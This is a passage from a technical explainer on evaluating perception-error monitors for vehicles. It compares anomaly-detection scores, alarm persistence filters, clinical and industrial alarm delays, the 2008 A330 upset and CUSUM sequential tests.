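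For each series, Lyu generated 41 "no-skill" outputs, which used no information about the anomaly. They included pure noise, slowly drifting random walks, single random spikes and regular spikes. Lyu compared them with six real detectors, including nearest-neighbour distance and Isolation Forest. A score failed on a series if any no-skill output reached 90% of the best real detector's result, and Lyu called a score "gameable" if it failed on at least a quarter of the series.

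With a single attempt, no replacement score was gameable on any of the six benchmarks. The results changed when Lyu kept only the best of several attempts, as a researcher does who trains a detector with many random seeds and publishes the best one. These are the failure rates on the UCR archive:

| Score | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
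| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

The affiliation score could be gamed by taking the best of three random outputs. With the best of 41, it failed more often than point adjustment, which failed on about 76% of series. Even a single random output had a median score of 0.68. Affiliation also tolerated alarms misplaced by four times the length of a typical anomaly, which would be eight seconds for a two-second violation. Each series in this archive has only one anomaly, so the anomaly's zone spans the whole series and an error of a few hundred steps looks small by comparison.

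VUS-ROC and VUS-PR differ for another reason. When a series has a single anomaly, a slowly drifting random score may happen to be high at the right time. Its ROC area therefore varies widely around one half, again because correlated frames have a small effective sample size, and the best of many draws can be excellent. High precision is much harder to reach by luck when only 0.34% of steps are abnormal, because almost every alarm is false. At the best of 41 attempts, VUS-ROC failed on 131 series where VUS-PR did not, and the reverse never happened.

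The ordering held on most of the other benchmarks, but the rates varied. On SMD's server data, where the real detectors were strong, affiliation failed on only 7% of series. On the NAB data, even VUS-PR failed on 25% and range-based F1 on 35%. Lyu chose the real detectors, and no benchmark contained driving perception. Still, the risk applies to perception monitors whenever developers try many seeds and thresholds on the same test recordings. Lyu recommends reporting the number of attempts and using scores based on precision and recall.

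*A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, November 2025) compared average scores instead of the best of many. It used synthetic series with 5% to 20% abnormal steps, three real benchmarks, four real detectors and three kinds of random prediction. It also degraded correct predictions in stages and used rank correlation to measure how consistently each score fell in the same order, where 1 means that it always did.

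| Score | Real detectors | Random predictions | Rank correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| VUS-PR | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| Composite F-score | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Range-based F1, early weighting | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Affiliation F1 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Delay-limited point adjustment | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Event F1 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Point-adjusted F1 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
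| NAB (rescaled to 0–1) | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.55 |

NAB barely separated real detectors from random predictions, and it tended to rise as prediction quality fell. Event F1 gave random predictions low scores but tracked quality less closely than most metrics. One likely reason is that the study degraded predictions by flipping individual steps, which scatters isolated false alarms. A few such alarms hardly change frame-level counts but sharply lower event precision. That sensitivity is justified for a vehicle, because each isolated alarm could be a separate interruption.

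The taxonomy sorts more than twenty scores by purpose, such as rewarding early detection, tolerating imprecise labels or reflecting the effort of checking alarms. It concludes that no single score meets every need and recommends small combinations. For early detection, it pairs a range-based score with PATE, which gives partial credit for detections in buffer zones before and after each anomaly.

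### What a score should guarantee

In *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (October 2025), Wagner, Nair and colleagues defined nine properties that a score should have and used proofs to check 37 scores against them. For example, a score should rise when a detector catches one more event and nothing else changes, or when the first alarm comes earlier. It should fall when the detector raises a redundant alarm during an event it has already caught, or when it raises more separate false alarms.

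None of the 37 scores had a majority of the nine properties. Point-wise F1 and point-adjusted F1 each had three, range-based F1 had one, and affiliation F1 had none. No score always falls when the number of separate false alarms rises, though a passenger would notice the increase.

A score fails a property if there is even one counterexample, so it can fail and still behave well in most cases. For example, event F1 normally falls as false-alarm episodes increase, but if the monitor catches no violations, it stays at zero however many false alarms there are. The properties also reflect choices that may not suit a vehicle. They require a stretch without violations to score higher with one minute-long false alarm than with two false alarms lasting one frame each. The long alarm could be worse if the car brakes throughout it.

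Wagner and colleagues then constructed a score, LARM, that has all nine properties, but a logically consistent score can still be unsuitable for safety. Under LARM, detecting every event perfectly adds less than 1 point in total, and each false alarm subtracts at least 2. A monitor that catches every violation but raises one false alarm therefore scores below −1, while a monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.

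Their second score, ALARM, has an adjustable tolerance for false alarms. Each event caught adds about one point, and a false alarm that touches no event subtracts 1/*t*. The default value of *t* is 2, which makes one missed violation as bad as two false alarms. Consider 100 hours of driving with two violations an hour:

| | Running example | Less sensitive monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 185 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
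| False-alarm episodes | 360 | 180 |
| Approximate ALARM score | 5 | 10 |

The less sensitive monitor gets the higher score, although it misses half of the violations. A larger *t* would reverse the ranking. With *t* set to 20, the more sensitive monitor would score about 167 and the less sensitive one about 91. ALARM at least makes the relative weight of missed violations and false alarms explicit, whereas in F1 it is implicit in the formula.

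The DQE score that Li and colleagues published in March 2026 also separates different kinds of behaviour before combining them. For each event, it has three parts, each between 0 and 1:

- capture: 1 if any alarm overlaps the event, otherwise 0
- near misses: higher if alarms just outside the event are close, short and few
- false alarms: higher if alarms far from the event are short and concentrated

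DQE averages the first two parts, multiplies the result by the third, and takes the square root. It then averages over all thresholds and events. In the earlier two-output example, it gives 0.20 to the output that covers a single anomaly and 1.00 to the one that detects them all. Li and colleagues also show two outputs whose false alarms have the same total length but are more scattered in one. Point-wise F1 is 0.13 for both, while DQE is 0.68 for the concentrated alarms and 0.54 for the scattered ones.

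DQE has its own weaknesses as a safety score. The capture part is 1 even if the only alarm comes in the last frame of a violation. In one example, alarms that were near an anomaly but never overlapped it scored as much as 0.67. The default width of the near-miss zone is half the period of the series, but driving has no natural period. Li and colleagues leave the choice of width to future work.

The penalty for scattering is also weaker than its description suggests. It divides time into bins and depends only on how many bins contain a false alarm. If each bin is one frame wide, a single ten-frame false alarm and ten isolated one-frame false alarms in the same zone receive the same penalty. Spreading alarms over the zones of several events does lower the score, which may explain the published example.

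### Which scores suit a safety monitor

The composite F-score suits a safety monitor better than the other single scores, because it counts missed episodes directly and random alarms don't inflate it. But its precision, like the number of false alarms per violation, improves when perception fails more often. At two violations an hour, the monitor in the running example produces 32 correct alarm frames and 36 false ones, so its precision is 47% and its composite score is 0.62. At 20 violations an hour, the same monitor would have a precision of 90% and a score of 0.91.

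VUS-PR and the plain area under the PR curve are useful for comparing monitors before anyone has chosen a threshold. Both use precision, which depends on the violation rate, so comparisons are fair only on the same recordings. Delay-limited scores can help tune a monitor if the delay limit comes from the vehicle's deadline. Affiliation, NAB and ordinary point adjustment are unsuitable as evidence for safety.

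The choice of score may matter most when picking the best detector. In Lyu's tests, the replacement scores ranked the six real detectors in broadly similar orders, but the top detector changed with the score on 84% of series. That figure is rough because there were only six detectors, but a developer installs one monitor and needs to know why it ranked first.

A single number is justified when someone has stated how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a missed violation is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the running example's total is 0.15 × 1,000 + 3.6, or about 154 false-alarm equivalents an hour. A different vehicle or road would need a different ratio. Readers can recalculate the total with a new ratio if the evaluation reports missed episodes and false-alarm episodes per hour separately, but they can't recover those two rates from an F-score.

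Evaluators should report the distribution of alarm delays separately, because both hourly counts treat an alarm after 0.2 seconds the same as one after 1.8 seconds if each falls within the violation. The average delay isn't enough, because it can improve when the monitor gets worse. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 100 violations after 0.2 seconds and the other 10 after 1.8 seconds, for an average delay of 0.36 seconds. If it missed those 10 altogether, its average delay over the violations it caught would fall to 0.2 seconds. The distribution should therefore include missed violations as infinite delays, so that in this second case it shows 10% of violations without an alarm however long the evaluator waits.

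## Filters that wait for an alarm to persist

A developer can reduce false alarms without changing the monitor by passing on only alarms that last for several frames or keep recurring. Engineers call this a persistence filter, or debouncing. The vehicle then responds to the filter's output instead of the monitor's, so the filter also delays correct alarms and removes some of them.

The usual filters are short algorithms:

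- *k* consecutive frames: add 1 to a counter in each alarm frame and reset it to 0 in each silent one. Pass the alarm on while the counter is at least *k*.
- *m* of the last *n* frames: pass the alarm on while at least *m* of the last *n* verdicts are alarms.
- Up-down counter: add 1 in each alarm frame and subtract 1 in each silent one, staying between 0 and a limit. Switch the alarm on at the limit and off at 0. Diagnostic software in cars commonly uses a counter like this before it records a fault.
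- On-delay and off-delay timers: an on-delay timer is the process industry's name for the consecutive-frame rule. An off-delay timer keeps an alarm on until a set number of consecutive frames have been silent.
- Hysteresis, or a deadband: switch the alarm on when the monitor's score rises above one threshold, such as 0.8, and off only when it falls below a lower one, such as 0.6.
- Latch: keep the alarm on until a person or another system resets it.

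The timeline applies five of these rules to the same twenty frames. The up-down counter has a limit of 3.

```
frame                    1   5    10   15   20
monitor's raw alarms     .A.AAA.AAA...A......
3 consecutive frames     .....A...A..........
3 of the last 4 frames   ....AAAAAAA.........
up-down counter          .....AAAAAAA........
off-delay of 3 frames    .AAAAAAAAAAA.AAA....
latch, never reset       .AAAAAAAAAAAAAAAAAAA
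```

The monitor raises four alarms. Requiring three consecutive alarm frames leaves two alarms, each one frame long. The three-of-four rule and the counter each produce one longer alarm, because one frame without an alarm doesn't reset them. The off-delay timer suppresses no alarms but joins the first three into one, which reduces the number of alarms but increases the total time in alarm.

Later examples include a two-of-three vote in a model of emergency braking and a consecutive-failure rule for a taxiing aircraft. Filter settings chosen for one frame rate don't work the same way at another, because three frames last 0.3 seconds at ten frames per second but 0.1 seconds at thirty.

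### A filter as a small Markov chain

Each filter needs to store very little about the past, so engineers can analyse it as a Markov chain whose states are the possible contents of its memory. For three consecutive frames there are four states:

```
          a             b              b
silent ------> 1 frame ------> 2 frames ------> 3 or more (alarm passed on)
```

A silent frame returns the chain to its first state from any other state. As in the two-state model, *a* is the chance that an alarm begins and *b* is the chance that it continues.

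In the running example, 0.1% of frames are false alarms and one in ten of those starts a run, so 0.01% of frames move the chain from "silent" to "1 frame". Nine tenths of these runs reach a second frame, and nine tenths of those reach a third. The chain therefore enters the alarm state in 0.0081% of frames, or 2.9 times an hour. To find the chance of detecting a violation, the analyst uses the alarm probabilities that apply during a violation, starts the chain in the violation's first frame, and follows it for 20 frames.

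Other filters need more states. An up-down counter can reach 2 from above or below, so when alarms persist, the chain must record the latest verdict as well as the count. For an *m*-of-*n* rule, the order of recent verdicts matters. *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Adnan, 2013) shows that a three-of-four rule needs seven states. For longer rules, Adnan gives a procedure that lists every possible memory state, drops those that can't recur and merges those that lead to the same behaviour.

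### Consecutive frames in the running example

The table shows how requiring *k* consecutive frames changes the false alarms and the share of 20-frame violations that the monitor detects before they end:

| *k* | False alarms per hour, independent frames | False alarms per hour, with persistence | Violations detected, independent frames | Violations detected, with persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
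| 1 (no filter) | 36 | 3.6 | nearly 100% | 92% |
| 3 | 0.000036 | 2.9 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 5 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.4 | 92% | 88% |
| 10 | 4 × 10⁻²⁶ | 1.4 | 32% | 80% |
| 20 | practically 0 | 0.5 | 1% | 63% |

If frames were independent, requiring an alarm to last three frames would cut false alarms by a factor of a million, to one in about three years of continuous driving, while barely reducing detection. If a false alarm instead has a 0.9 probability of continuing into the next frame, the same filter removes only about a fifth of false alarms, because 81% of them last at least three frames.

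Assuming that misses are independent across frames also exaggerates the harm the filter does. Under this assumption, the monitor would detect only a third of violations at *k* = 10, because one frame in five is a miss and a single miss resets the count. When misses cluster, the alarm frames cluster too, so a typical violation contains a long unbroken alarm and the monitor still detects 80% of violations.

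At two violations an hour, waiting for ten frames removes 2.2 false alarms an hour but still adds 0.24 missed violations, or about one for every nine false alarms avoided. If a missed violation counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, as in the earlier weighting, the filter would raise the total from 154 to about 394 false-alarm equivalents an hour.

The false-alarm column depends on the Markov model, but the rule behind it doesn't:

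- filtered false alarms per hour = false alarms per hour × share of false alarms that last at least *k* frames

The earlier mixture of brief flickers and long occlusions has the same mean run length, but filtering affects it differently. A ten-frame filter would leave 0.7 false alarms an hour instead of 1.4, because it removes most of the flickers. A 50-frame filter would leave 0.15 instead of 0.02, because many of the occlusions last longer than five seconds. A developer who has kept the raw verdicts in order can apply each candidate filter to the recording and count the remaining alarms without fitting a model.

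### Allowing gaps

An *m*-of-*n* rule seems to offer a way out, since it tolerates an occasional missed frame. Under independence the improvement is dramatic:

| Filter | False alarms per hour, with persistence | Violations detected, independent frames | Violations detected, with persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 consecutive frames | 1.4 | 32% | 80% |
| 8 of the last 10 frames | 1.7 | 94% | 84% |

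With persistence, the rule gains only four percentage points. Misses last 20 frames on average when the violation is long enough, so allowing two missed frames in ten helps little. False alarms increase slightly because a run of eight frames is now enough to trigger one.

Up-down counters can look even more powerful. *Hardware Fingerprinting for the ARINC 429 Avionic Bus* (2020) analyses a "suspicion counter" for an aircraft data bus, where a detector judges whether each transmitted word comes from the right device. At 610 words per second, a counter with a limit of 50 would keep the chance of a false alarm during a ten-hour flight close to zero, even if the detector wrongly flagged 40% of legitimate words. With a limit of 100, the system would detect an intruder within about two seconds, even if the detector flagged only 60% of rogue words.

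The counter works so well because, with fewer than half of the words flagged, it falls more often than it rises. This assumes that each word is flagged independently of the others. A burst of interference that made 50 words in a row look wrong, which takes 0.08 seconds, would fill the counter by itself. In the running example, a counter with a limit of 10 leaves about 1.4 false alarms an hour, the same as requiring ten consecutive frames, because the gaps between false alarms average 17 minutes and the counter returns to zero long before the next one.

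### Timers in process plants

Chemical plants and power stations have used these filters for decades because their operators face far more alarms than they can handle. Adnan recounts that two operators had 275 alarms to deal with in the last ten minutes before a 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven.

Engineers there usually judge a timer by its false-alarm rate, its missed-alarm rate (their name for the miss rate) and its average delay from the start of a fault to the first alarm. If a normal sample exceeds the threshold with probability *p*, and *q* is 1 − *p*, then a timer that needs *n* samples to switch on and *m* to switch off has this false-alarm rate:

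- false-alarm rate = *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*)
- *A* = *p*ⁿ × (1 + *q* + … + *q*ᵐ⁻¹)
- *B* = *q*ᵐ × (1 + *p* + … + *p*ⁿ⁻¹)

The formula for the missed-alarm rate has the same form, but it uses the probabilities for a fault and swaps the two settings. In one design exercise, Adnan sets limits of 4% for false alarms, 3% for missed alarms and six samples for the average delay. Readings average 0 in normal operation and 2 after a fault, the threshold is 0.67, and the timer needs the same number of samples to switch on as to switch off.

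| Samples required | False-alarm and missed-alarm rates | Average delay, in samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.3% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 13.8% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.6% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 7.7 |

Only the four-sample timer meets all the limits, but the table's error rates and delays are based on different spreads of faulty readings. The error rates match a standard deviation of 2, while the delays match a variance of 2, which is a smaller spread. With a standard deviation of 2 throughout, the four-sample timer's average delay would be about seven samples, and no timer in the table would meet all the limits.

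The formulas and the table assume independent samples, as Adnan states. They also measure the share of time taken up by false alarms, which can move in the opposite direction from the number of false alarms. In the earlier example of an alarm in every other frame for two seconds, an off-delay of two frames merges ten one-frame alarms into one 20-frame alarm. This doubles the share of time but cuts the number of alarms by 90%.

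Hysteresis can also make the delay look misleadingly short. In another of Adnan's examples, an alarm that switches on at 1.5 and off below 0.5 has an average delay of 0.65 samples. If it switches off only below −2.5, the average delay falls to 0.08 samples because the alarm is usually on already. By the same model, this second alarm would be on for about 91% of normal time, compared with 9% for the first.

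Adnan also rejects the common belief that a ten-second timer delays every alarm by about ten seconds. A missed sample restarts the count, so the real delay is often longer. Wang and Chen, in *Online reduction of chattering alarms due to random noise and oscillation*, give the average for independent samples, where *d* is the chance of an alarm in each sample during a fault:

- average number of samples until the alarm = (1 − *d*ᵏ) ÷ ((1 − *d*) × *d*ᵏ)

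With *d* = 0.8 and *k* = 10, this is 42 frames, or 4.2 seconds. For the persistent monitor in the running example, the average would be 17 frames if the violation continued indefinitely, compared with 5 frames without a filter. Assuming independent frames again makes the filter look worse than it is, but the filter still adds 12 frames, more than the 9 expected from its setting. A fixed wait can matter a great deal on the road. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 suppressed braking for one second.

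Timers work best when false alarms are much shorter than the time available to respond. At a power station in Shandong, China, Wang and Chen examined an alarm on the spread of temperatures in a generator. It went off 1,117 times in 24 hours, and every alarm lasted less than six seconds. The default 20-second timer would have removed them all, but a six-second timer would have done the same with less delay.

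A second alarm at the same plant, on the water level in a heater, was harder to filter because the level oscillated. The alarm went off 244 times in a day and had behaved this way for more than six months. Only 101 of the silences between alarms were shorter than 20 seconds, so a 20-second timer could not merge alarms separated by longer silences. Wang and Chen's method tests whether the lengths of recent alarms or silences are regular. If they are, it sets the timer to their average length plus a margin, up to the longest delay the plant can accept.

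### Alarm delays in intensive care

Published data on how long alarms last is better for hospitals than for perception monitors. *Improving alarm performance in the medical intensive care unit* (Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow, 2009) reports that clinicians ignored 41% of alarms. *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU* (Pierson, 2009), a physician's summary of the data, reports that observers spent 200 hours in the rooms of 22 patients on ventilators and recorded 1,214 alarms, or about six an hour. Staff acted on 23% of the alarms within five minutes, and nobody came into the room for another 36%.

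Görges and colleagues then calculated that a 14-second delay would have removed 51% of the alarms that led to no action, and a 19-second delay 67%. Combining the 19-second delay with automatic detection of routine care, such as washing or repositioning the patient, would have reduced these alarms from 934 to 274.

The reported durations also allow a rough test of the two-state Markov model. The median alarm lasted 17 seconds. A model with a constant chance of ending and the same median comes close for alarms of up to a minute:

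| Alarms shorter than | Observed | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 45% | 46% |
| 30 seconds | 74% | 71% |
| 60 seconds | 89% | 91% |

The longest alarm, however, lasted more than 17 minutes, which would practically never happen under the model. As with perception errors, a constant persistence probability fits ordinary alarms well but the longest ones badly.

The figures are less informative about safety. About 546 alarms lasted less than 15 seconds, and roughly 476 of the alarms without any action ended within 14 seconds. That leaves up to about 70 short alarms among the 280 or so that staff acted on, so a 15-second delay might have suppressed up to a quarter of the useful alarms. Some of these may have been short because a nurse fixed the problem. With a delay, those alarms would have lasted longer and still sounded, but later. Pierson suggests that alarms for events such as a stopped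 heart or stopped breathing should sound at once, while others wait.

A larger collection of recordings shows the same gradual effect. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* simulated alarm settings on 94,575 hours of data from 3,430 patients. With a low-oxygen threshold of 85%, these are the expected alarms per patient per day:

| Delay | 20 s | 25 s | 30 s | 35 s | 40 s |
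|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

Doubling the 20-second delay removes 44% of the alarms. Keeping the delay at 20 seconds and lowering the threshold from 85% to 83% would remove 60%, but it would also miss some patients whose oxygen is low.

The benefit varies with the measurement. In *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, waiting an extra ten seconds could remove up to 42% of low-oxygen alarms and 55% of slow-heartbeat alarms, but only 11% of low-blood-pressure alarms. The blood-pressure readings came from a non-invasive method that typically measures every few minutes, so there may have been no new reading during the wait.

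These results are calculations from recordings, not trials of delayed alarms on patients. The surgical study describes its reductions as hypothetical maximums, and *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* did not assess the risk of missing or delaying true alarms. A perception developer who replays recorded alarms through a filter can assess that risk, because annotated driving data show which alarms were correct.

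Some patient monitors vary how long they wait before sounding an alarm. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors in Improving the Safety* describes a "Smart Alarm Delay" that depends on how far and for how long a reading has exceeded its limit. This rule can respond quickly to a large excess and wait longer for a small one, which a filter that receives only yes-or-no outputs can't do.

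### Longer windows in a learned monitor

A learned monitor can use several frames without a fixed waiting rule. Yatbaz and colleagues published a monitor in October 2026 that reads a short sequence of laser scans and immediately outputs a verdict on the latest one. They varied only the number of scans. The ranking score below is the same measure as before, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Scans read | Time spanned | Ranking score | Error-free frames with an alarm, when catching 95% of errors |
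|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.679 | 82.6% |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 0.694 | 79.8% |
| 4 | 1.5 s | 0.692 | 82.7% |
| 6 | 2.5 s | 0.697 | 78.1% |
| 8 | 3.5 s | 0.697 | 77.4% |

Lengthening the window beyond two scans barely changed the ranking. The false alarm rate at high recall was about five percentage points lower with eight scans than with one, but four scans were no better than one. The choice of which detector layers to monitor mattered about as much as the window length. With the best pair of layers, going from one scan to four reduced the false alarm rate from 81.8% to 75.9%.

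Yatbaz and colleagues also tested the detector's own confidence as a warning signal. It scored 0.436, worse than guessing, and simple averaging over four frames did not help, with a score of 0.423. Smoothing removes random variation from a signal, but it can't add missing information about errors.

Correlation between readings limits how much smoothing reduces noise, even when the signal is informative. Averaging eight independent readings reduces the standard deviation of the noise by 65%. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.9 that fades with distance as in the two-state model, the reduction is only 12%. The scans in these experiments were half a second apart. At ten scans per second, eight scans would span only 0.7 seconds and resemble one another much more.

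All these false-alarm figures are shares of frames. The longer window may have removed whole false alarms or only shortened them, so its effect on the number of interruptions is unknown.

### Persistent false alarms

A false alarm with a lasting cause can outlast any practical delay. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević address one such cause in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*. In their design, a main system plans the car's path and a simpler monitor checks that the path stays within the space it estimates to be free. The monitor's estimate of an obstacle's size is less precise than the main system's, so it may reject a safe path for as long as the car is near that obstacle. If the car brakes suddenly as a result, the vehicle behind may hit it.

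Mehmed and colleagues' remedy is for the monitor to send its map of free space to the planner, which then uses only the space that both have identified as free. A correctly working planner then no longer proposes paths that a correctly working monitor would reject. They prove this with a model checker, a program that checks a property across all possible behaviours of a model, but their model is abstract and allows only one component to fail at a time. The car may have to take a less comfortable path, but it doesn't have to wait before responding to a real danger.

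A latch would have kept the car braking in the deer simulation when the sensors briefly stopped disagreeing, but it also makes persistent and repeated false alarms more harmful. In the running example, a latch that lasts until the end of the trip would put 70% of 20-minute trips into the fallback. Requiring the alarm to persist for ten consecutive frames before the latch engages reduces this to 37%. *On the use of delay timers and latches for efficient alarm design* compares the two devices using the same kind of Markov chain.

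### Errors whose timing defeats the filter

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth suddenly pitched nose-down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), records injuries to at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. One of the aircraft's three data units had been sending brief false values, or spikes, and some had passed the filters in the flight control computers.

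The spikes that mattered were in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The computers checked the three units' values 25 times a second. If one value differed too much from the middle one for more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. For steering, they used the average of units 1 and 2. If either value deviated, they used the last valid average for 1.2 seconds instead.

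Either rule could handle a single spike. ATSB describes a sequence that passed both:

1. A spike in unit 1 starts the 1.2-second replacement period, but ends within a second, so the computers do not reject the unit.
2. Another spike is present when the 1.2 seconds end.
3. The computers accept the current average without comparing it with the third unit and without limiting how fast it can change.

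Airbus reproduced the first nose-down movement in a simulation. Unit 1 gave 50.6 degrees and unit 2 gave 2.3, so the computers used an average of about 26 degrees. They responded as though the aircraft were close to stalling and moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees.

The aircraft type and the closely related A340 had together flown more than 28 million hours with these rules, and this was the only known case. A single fault was producing spikes repeatedly, which gave the dangerous spacing of 1.2 seconds many chances to occur. Two independent spikes that far apart would have been extraordinarily unlikely. The ATSB found that the design and testing had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit, and Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

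Filters on perception alarms can similarly miss intermittent alarms. If a monitor repeatedly raises an alarm for nine frames and then is silent for one, a filter that requires ten consecutive alarm frames never passes the alarm on, although the monitor is in alarm 90% of the time. An eight-of-ten rule passes it on in the eighth frame, and an up-down counter with a limit of 10 does so in the twelfth. If alarms alternate with silent frames, as they might for the flickering detections that Ganiuly and colleagues simulated, the up-down counter never gets past 1. A counter that adds 2 for an alarm and subtracts 1 for a silent frame would reach 10 after 17 of these alternating frames, but also during a false alarm of only five frames.

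## Sequential tests that accumulate evidence over frames

A persistence filter waits the same number of frames whether the monitor's score is slightly high or far beyond anything seen in normal driving. A sequential test adds up evidence instead, so a strong signal sets off the alarm sooner than a weak one. The best-known sequential test is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It updates a running total in every frame:

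- new total = old total + score − *k*, or 0 if that is negative

The constant *k* makes the total tend to fall when nothing is wrong and rise during a violation. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold *h*. In this example, the score is in standard deviations above its normal average, *k* is 1, *h* is 5, and a violation begins in frame 5:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
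|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Score − *k* | −0.7 | 1.5 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Total | 0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 (alarm) |

The isolated high score in frame 2 fades from the total within two frames. The violation's moderate scores take four frames to reach the threshold. If they had all been 4, the total would have reached 6 in frame 6, and a single score of 6 would have reached the threshold in frame 5. A filter requiring three consecutive scores above 1.5 would have raised the alarm in frame 7 in all three cases.

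If engineers know how likely each score is in normal operation and during a violation, they can replace "score − *k*" with the log-likelihood ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the score's probability during a violation to its probability in normal operation. The method also works for a monitor that gives only yes-or-no verdicts. If such a monitor raises an alarm on 1% of normal frames and 80% of violation frames, each alarm frame adds ln(0.8 ÷ 0.01) = 4.38 to the total, and each silent frame subtracts 1.60.

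### Average run length and expected delay

Two averages describe a sequential test. The average run length to false alarm is the expected number of frames until the first alarm if no violation ever occurs. The worst-case expected delay is the average number of frames from the start of a violation to the alarm, given the starting time and earlier scores that make this average largest. For CUSUM, the expected delay is longest when the running total is zero at the start of the violation.

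Gary Lorden introduced this worst-case measure in 1971. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, he also gave the first proof that Page's CUSUM test is nearly optimal under this measure, meaning that no other test can do appreciably better as the required run length grows. George Moustakides showed in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal for any required run length. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) restates the conditions for that result, including independent observations. Both distributions must also be known.

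Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey these results and give the approximation that engineers use most:

- delay ≈ ln(average run length) ÷ information per frame

The information per frame is the average log-likelihood ratio during a violation, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average amount by which the total rises in each violation frame, and the logarithm of the run length is the height that the total must reach. For the yes-or-no monitor, with one false alarm allowed per 1,000 hours:

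- information per frame = 0.8 × 4.38 − 0.2 × 1.60 = 3.19
- average run length = 1,000 × 36,000 = 36 million frames, whose logarithm is 17.4
- delay ≈ 17.4 ÷ 3.19 = 5.5 frames

A direct calculation for independent frames gives an average of 5.7 frames and a false alarm about every 2,500 hours, which is better than the target. Four alarm frames in a row are enough to reach the threshold. A filter that always required four in a row would have a similar false-alarm rate, one per 2,800 hours, but would take 7.2 frames on average because every silent frame resets its count.

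Because the delay grows logarithmically, reducing false alarms tenfold adds only 0.7 frames. The information per frame matters much more. When the laser-scan monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues is set to catch half of the frames with errors, each verdict carries only 0.16 units of information, so meeting the same target would take about 110 frames, even if the frames were independent.

### What dependence does to the threshold

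Suppose alarm frames still make up 1% of normal frames and 80% of violation frames, but false alarms and misses persist from one frame to the next with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95, as in the running example. False alarms now begin 36 times an hour, and 73% of them last at least four frames. The test therefore raises about 26 false alarms an hour, although its threshold was set to allow at most one in 1,000 hours. The average delay also rises to about nine frames, because a fifth of violations begin during a run of misses.

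Statisticians have three main remedies for dependence between frames. The first is to use likelihoods that include it. Xie and colleagues replace each frame's probability with its probability given all the earlier frames. *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM* (Cooper and Meyn, 2024) describes the version for Markov chains, which compares the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. A second consecutive alarm frame then adds only ln(0.9875 ÷ 0.9) = 0.09 to the total instead of 4.38, because alarm frames tend to follow one another in normal driving too.

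The average information per frame falls from 3.19 to 0.08, and the approximate delay needed to limit false alarms to one per 1,000 hours grows from 5.5 frames to 210, or 21 seconds. The approximation is rough here, but a simpler check also gives a long delay. With 36 false alarms an hour, a filter may let through only one in 36,000, and it would have to wait about 100 frames to block the rest.

Nearly five false alarms an hour last at least 20 frames, as long as a whole violation, and their verdicts are identical to those from a violation that the monitor detects in every frame. No rule that uses only these verdicts can meet the false-alarm target and still catch most violations. Better likelihoods make the stated false-alarm rate accurate, but only a more informative monitor can shorten the delay again.

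The second remedy is thinning, or using only some of the frames. Even at one frame every three seconds, a false alarm would be followed by another in 5% of cases instead of 1%, and four samples would span nine seconds. For a moving robot, sampling by distance can work better than sampling by time, since a robot that stands still keeps seeing the same thing. *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2026) combines CUSUM with sampling by distance for a swarm of robots, which estimate the correlation between their samples as they move.

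The third remedy is to set the threshold from whole recordings. For example, a developer could run the test on 99 normal trips and record the highest total in each. If a new trip is statistically like the others, the chance that its highest total exceeds all 99 is at most 1%, however strongly the frames within a trip depend on one another. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses this kind of calibration to limit the chance of any false alarm during a robot's successful attempt at a task. The guarantee covers only attempts up to a fixed length, and the calibration requires many separate attempts rather than many frames.

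### Violations that end by themselves

The classical theory assumes that a change lasts forever, so a late alarm is still worth something. A perception error may end after two seconds, or cause a crash before the alarm. Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov developed tests for such transient changes, in which an alarm after a fixed window counts as a miss. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017) applies the criterion to satellite navigation:

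- minimise the worst-case chance that no alarm comes within the permitted delay
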